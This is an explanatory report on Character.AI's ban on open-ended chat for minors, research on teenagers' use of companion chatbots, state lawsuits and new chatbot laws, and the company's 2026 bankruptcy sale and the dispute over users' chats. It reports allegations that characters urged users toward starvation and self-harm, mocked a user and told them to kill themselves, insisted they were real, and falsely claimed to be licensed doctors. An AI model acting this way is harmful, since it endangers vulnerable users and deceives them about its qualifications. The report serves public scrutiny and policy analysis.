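Minors could still make images and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The company also offered them Stories, a visual format in which the user chooses how the plot develops. This format leaves much less room to confide in a character or fall in love with it. But the old chats could include the conversations that had worried the company, and a teenager who missed a character could reread them.

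In 2026 the company announced further measures for all users. It said it would help people who expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm to find support, monitor conversations more closely and let users block one another (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). State attorneys general say it also assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. Such a score could in principle carry a warning from one conversation to the next, which a keyword notice cannot do, but how well the company's scores did this is unknown.

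Outsiders also can't easily tell how many minors got past the age checks. Giella reports that, according to the states, minors held more than 2.1 million of over 21 million American accounts in late 2026. That figure counts only accounts with a minor's age on them, so it leaves out children who registered as adults and whom the model missed.

Testing the ban properly would mean opening accounts with false adult birth dates, using them as a teenager would, and recording how long the company took to notice. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), published two months after the ban, instead examined characters that play therapists. It warned that such chatbots may falsely claim professional qualifications and worsen loneliness.

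### Companion use and wellbeing

Companion chatbots are common among American teenagers, though estimates vary with the question asked. In a national survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, commissioned by Common Sense Media, 72% had used an AI companion and 52% used one several times a month, according to AirDroid's *Is Character AI Safe for Kids?*. Wilkins's *Children Falling Apart as They Become Addicted to AI* reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 64% used AI chatbots of any kind, and about 30% did so at least daily.

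The figure for companions is higher than the figure for chatbots, even though every companion is a chatbot. This is probably partly because one survey measured whether teenagers had ever used a companion and the other measured current use. Teenagers may also count ChatGPT as a companion if they have chatted to it about their day. The 72% figure includes people who tried a companion once out of curiosity, so it is a poor guide to how many teenagers have the kind of attachment described in the lawsuits.

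Surveys like these question users at only one point in time, so they cannot show how using a companion affects people. Suppose a survey found that the heaviest users were also the most depressed. Long hours with a character might have made them depressed by reducing their sleep and time with friends. Or they might have been depressed first and turned to a character because it was always available. Something else, such as bullying or a move to a new school, might also have caused both the depression and the heavy use.

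In the lawsuits, J.F.'s mother says his decline began when he first used the app, while Juliana Peralta's parents say she already felt isolated.

Clinicians who looked at the chatbots expected teenagers' problems to lead them to use the chatbots, and the chatbots to worsen those problems. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised on the ParentsTogether test, lists loneliness and emotional distress among the ordinary reasons teenagers try AI companions. Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating disorder prevention, told Futurism that people who seek out diet-coach characters are probably at high risk already. She added that nobody had yet studied the effects of such chatbots well, but that similar material in older formats does increase disordered eating. So even if a teenager was already ill, the chatbot may have made the illness worse.

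Some teenagers probably benefit. In its assessment, Common Sense Media says characters can encourage creative writing, offer sensible advice on friendship and peer pressure, and give teenagers a place to talk without judgement. It mentions two studies, often cited by companion developers, which suggest that companions may relieve loneliness, but it doubts that the benefit is widespread or lasting. A short study would also record a success if a chatbot comforted someone on a bad evening, even if it left them lonelier after six months.

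The ban cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds, who are otherwise much alike, so a researcher with regular surveys of both groups could compare how their moods changed after November 2025. The researcher would have to account for teenagers who lied about their age, and follow both groups for long enough to distinguish the initial distress of losing a character from any later improvement.

### Whether to bar minors

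The argument for a ban is that every milder measure had failed at least one test. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the decision. Seven months earlier, Common Sense Media had recommended keeping minors off the service, arguing that its benefits and risks come together. A character that listens without judgement may agree with something dangerous an hour later.

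Losing a chatbot companion suddenly can also be risky. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, an expert told parents that the ban could be "a vulnerable time", because at least some suicidal behaviour had followed the abrupt loss of a chatbot. Sewell's mother later interpreted his despondency after losing his phone as partly withdrawal and partly grief. The company's shrinking daily limit was a sensible response to this danger, but it gave teenagers less than four weeks to end attachments that some had formed over a year or more. The danger is a good reason to phase out access more slowly, with a counsellor available. Severe distress at losing a chatbot is itself a sign of dependence, so the danger is only a weak reason to let the attachment continue.

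Adults also lose some privacy to age checks. The company ran its age model on every user, and adults it misjudged might have to show their face or an identity document. Futurism reported that the tool analysed users' connected accounts and their chats, which many people had believed were private. Common Sense Media thinks age checks can increasingly protect privacy. That is more plausible for a system that confirms only that someone is over 18 than for one that estimates age from their conversations.

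It is also unclear where the barred teenagers went. Character.AI was the only companion service in Common Sense Media's tests that officially admitted teenagers, so those who wanted another companion would probably have to claim to be adults, and would then get replies meant for adults. Meta does not let teenagers talk to its AI characters either, according to its *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

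Others may have moved to general assistants, which Common Sense Media considers possibly less risky than companions for a teenager who wants someone to listen. But general assistants are not reliably safe. In October 2026 a watchdog group found that some protections in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, and it too called the risk to children "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

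## State lawsuits, new laws and the bankruptcy sale

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, one day after court filings disclosed the families' settlements, which did not bind the states. Kentucky mainly claims that the company misled the public about how safe its product was. That claim does not require proof that a chatbot caused a death, which Garcia would have had to prove to a jury in her son's case.

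### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued the company and its two founders, but not Google, in a state court. It was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Coleman's *Complaint* (2026) rests mainly on the state's consumer protection act. He alleges that the defendants deceived users and parents about safety, and used what children confided to characters to train the language model and earn subscription money. He also invokes Kentucky's privacy laws, including one that took effect a week before the suit and gives special protection to data about children under 13. Finally, he claims unjust enrichment, which would require the defendants to hand over their profits.

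The state wants $2,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer protection act. The total would depend on what a court counts as one violation. If each misled user counted as one, 10,000 misled Kentuckians would bring the total to $20 million. Coleman also wants an injunction against further deception, and each breach could bring a penalty of up to $25,000.

To show deception, Coleman compared the company's public statements with what its characters wrote. Shazeer said in January 2023 that the service would be "super super helpful" to people who were lonely or depressed. A year later, the company's website said the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Anand, the chief executive, spoke in October 2025 of the need to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet". Anand was describing an ambition, and courts often treat vague boasts as ordinary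 sales talk. Coleman makes a stronger claim when he alleges that the company never told Kentucky's parents that characters would insist they were real, or would talk about sex and self-harm.

Claims about the company's own advertising also avoid much of the free-speech dispute in Garcia's case, where Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Coleman's suit still faces part of that dispute because he also calls the app "defective and unreasonably dangerous" based on what its characters wrote. He argues that Section 230 doesn't protect the company because its own model produced the replies.

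In the complaint, Coleman criticises the company's long reliance on stated birth dates to check age, and says a teenager could stop the weekly reports to parents by changing an email address. He also alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat after the November 2025 ban by giving a false birth date, but his evidence for this is weaker. He cites "work arounds" that he calls widely known, and a December 2025 *60 Minutes* broadcast in which researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message. The researchers did this after the company had announced its changes, but he doesn't say whether the ban had taken effect by then.

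### What the company's records added

Coleman had to black out parts of the January complaint because they came from documents the company had given his office in confidence. He filed the full text on 7 October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several restored passages, all from 2025. One character allegedly insulted a user who was worried about their weight and recommended starvation. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. In March 2025 someone wrote to the help centre about a character that had mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves. The January text had already said that the help centre sent an automatic reply promising to look into it.

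Unlike the conversations that campaigners and journalists had published, these came from real users who weren't trying to provoke a bad reply for a test. They also took place after the company introduced its teen model in December 2024. But Oberoi notes that the complaint mostly leaves out the users' ages, beyond stating that some were children. Conversations with adults aren't evidence about the teen model. Like the families' lawsuits, the complaint also can't show how common such replies were.

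The company has generally answered that it "always prioritized safety for all users", as it told *60 Minutes*. It also called its 2025 restrictions on teenagers "more conservative than our peers", in a statement that Giella quotes. Oberoi tried to get similar replies from the service in October 2026 and couldn't, but one reporter's attempt is weak evidence of improvement. A Google spokesperson said Google took no part in developing Character.AI's products, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *聊天机器人怂恿用户自残、挨饿，Character.AI遭肯塔基州指控“产品存在缺陷”* (2026). No court has ruled on whether Kentucky's allegations are true.

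### Doctors, therapists and other inquiries

Pennsylvania filed a narrower lawsuit in May 2026, alleging that the company was allowing the unlicensed practice of medicine because a character had presented itself to the public as a licensed doctor. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the state asked for an immediate order to stop the practice.

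Pennsylvania may not need an injured patient to bring its case, because a licensing law exists to stop unqualified people from offering treatment before anyone gets hurt. But actors and novelists also portray doctors, and nobody asks them for a licence. According to the Kentucky complaint, the company responded to such chatbot characters in December 2024 with a stronger disclaimer telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. How much a disclaimer helps probably depends on what the character does next. A character that claims a licence and then answers a user's questions about their own symptoms is much closer to what the law forbids than a plainly fictional surgeon in a hospital drama.

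Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had already opened an investigation into Character.AI and other companies over children's privacy and safety in December 2024, days after the two Texas mothers sued. In August 2025 he opened another, into whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental-health support. Several other states investigated together after Garcia's lawsuit and identified "potential consumer protection and privacy violations", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

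In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered Character Technologies and six other companies to provide information on how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits and made money from engagement. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

### From the Senate hearing to new laws

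On 16 September 2025, Garcia and A.F. testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Adam Raine's father, who was suing OpenAI, appeared with them. Six weeks later Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions. The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. The company didn't cite the bill as a reason, but it had an incentive to act before Congress did.

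California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a ban on minors using the chatbots. Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI adopted a ban on open-ended chat for minors.

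| Measure | Main duties | Extra rules for minors | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled; keep and publish a procedure for suicidal users | A reminder at least every three hours to take a break; limits on some sexual content | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Disclose at the start and every three hours; keep a procedure for suicidal users | Hourly disclosure; no manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
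| Oregon SB 1546 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; keep a procedure for suicidal users | Break reminders; limits on sexual content | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act (federal bill, as introduced) | Check every user's age; disclose every 30 minutes | No access to AI companions | Lapses unless enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 |

SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This could matter more to families than the reminders, because a California parent can now cite a statute that requires a procedure for suicidal users. Garcia had to argue from general product law that the company should have had one.

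But the law covers only part of what the families alleged. Its sexual-content rule for minors covers explicit images and chatbots that directly tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Much of the role-play in the lawsuits was written fiction, which may not fall into either category. The law also requires a procedure for suicidal users but doesn't guarantee that the procedure will recognise them, and the company's keyword notice had the same weakness.

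Washington's law would apply more directly to an exchange like Sewell Setzer's last one. It requires companies to prevent manipulative techniques with minors, including mimicking a romantic partner and making a child feel guilty for leaving. It would cover a character that begs a 14-year-old to come home, even if no message mentions sex or suicide. Like SB 243, its rules for minors mostly depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor, so they may not protect a child who has given an adult's birth date. The GUARD Act addresses this by requiring real age assurance for all users, which reduces adults' privacy.

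### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or is sold under court supervision. Investors had valued the company at over a billion dollars in March 2023. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* says the company blamed high development costs. The lawsuits evidently contributed to its trouble, but neither explanation establishes how much, so we can't conclude that they caused the bankruptcy.

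Character.AI estimated its debts and its assets each at $50 million to $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. The company would close the service if no buyer wanted to keep it running.

Disney made the opening bid, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims belonging to the company. Because the licence is non-exclusive, someone else could buy the platform and keep using the same technology. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters because the company's chatbots were "known, in some cases, to be sexually exploitive", according to Disney's letter, which is quoted in the Kentucky complaint.

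The bidder for the platform itself was harder to identify. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, and Character Technologies chose it as the initial bidder the next day. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that it offered $10 million and would take on some liabilities. Character Technologies asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure would expose the backer's investment strategy. The backer was nevertheless revealed to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Giella reports that the judge then approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder.

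The auction on 1 December raised the price considerably. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million for the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

### The dispute over users' chats

The platform's value depends partly on its users, whose conversations would go to the buyer. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, including Republicans and Democrats, objected to the proposed sale terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists the District of Columbia and 41 states, not including Texas. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had told characters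 playing therapists and doctors about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the company had linked each chat to a profile and an internet address.

The states' main complaint was that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete a user's data on request, and would let it pass the data on to another company. Character.AI had told users in that policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Federal law also forbids companies to share personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. The attorneys general wanted the court to reject both the terms and the choice of Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

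The company answered some of this the day after the auction. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) said that the transaction "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Adults' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data.

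If the final contract says the same, this is a real concession that removes about a tenth of the American accounts from the sale. It probably doesn't remove every child's chats, since some children registered as adults. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 may also have an adult account that still contains the old conversations. The states had anticipated this and told the court that state law protects chats "created when they were minors" as well as other sensitive conversations.

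Smirks and Pangs is also buying the model, which Kentucky alleges the company improved using children's conversations. Excluding the chats from the sale would not undo any such training.

The company didn't say in its announcement what will happen to the minors' data that stays behind. Deleting it would protect the children's privacy, but some of it may be evidence that families cannot get elsewhere. A court could order the company to keep the records sealed until the remaining claims are over, and then delete them.

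At the states' urging, the court had also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who reviews how a sale would affect users' data. Giella reports that the ombudsman dropped an objection to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder once the bidder's backer was known. That objection concerned the choice of bidder, so withdrawing it did not settle the states' objections about the chats.

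### What the sale means for the lawsuits

As of 5 December 2026, the court had approved neither sale. The judge was due to consider the two sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around 31 December.

A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, including injury suits. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks for a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as bankruptcy law allows. If the sale goes through on those terms, a family whose child was harmed before it would normally have to claim against the money left in Character Technologies, not against the new owner.

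The two winning bids bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the lowest estimate of the company's debts, and the costs of the bankruptcy will be paid from it first. Insurance or other assets might add to that amount. Families could still sue Google or the founders, since the pause on lawsuits usually protects only the bankrupt company, but they would have to prove that those defendants were responsible themselves.

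Parents who do not yet know about a child's conversations could miss a bankruptcy court's deadline for claims. J.F.'s parents took months to discover that he used the app. Such families may still be able to sue the buyer despite a sale order. In 2016 a federal appeals court let drivers sue the new General Motors over ignition faults from before the bankruptcy sale, because the old company had known of the danger and had not properly notified them. A parent would need to show something similar about Character Technologies, and a judge might not accept the comparison.

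The states are better placed because governments can keep enforcing their laws during a bankruptcy. Kentucky and Pennsylvania can still seek court orders and ask a judge to set penalties, though they must collect any money through the bankruptcy like other creditors. An order against a company that no longer runs the app would achieve little by itself. Coleman therefore asks in the complaint for one that also binds successors, but the new owner would probably argue that the sale frees it from any such order.

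The new owner would still have to obey the law in its own conduct. That obligation matters because Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was voluntary, and the states warned in October that a purchaser could reverse it. The company says in a press release that Smirks and Pangs is committed to its safety and privacy standards, but the attorneys general want conditions in the sale order itself. The sale is planned to close on 31 December, the day before Washington's and Oregon's chatbot laws take effect.
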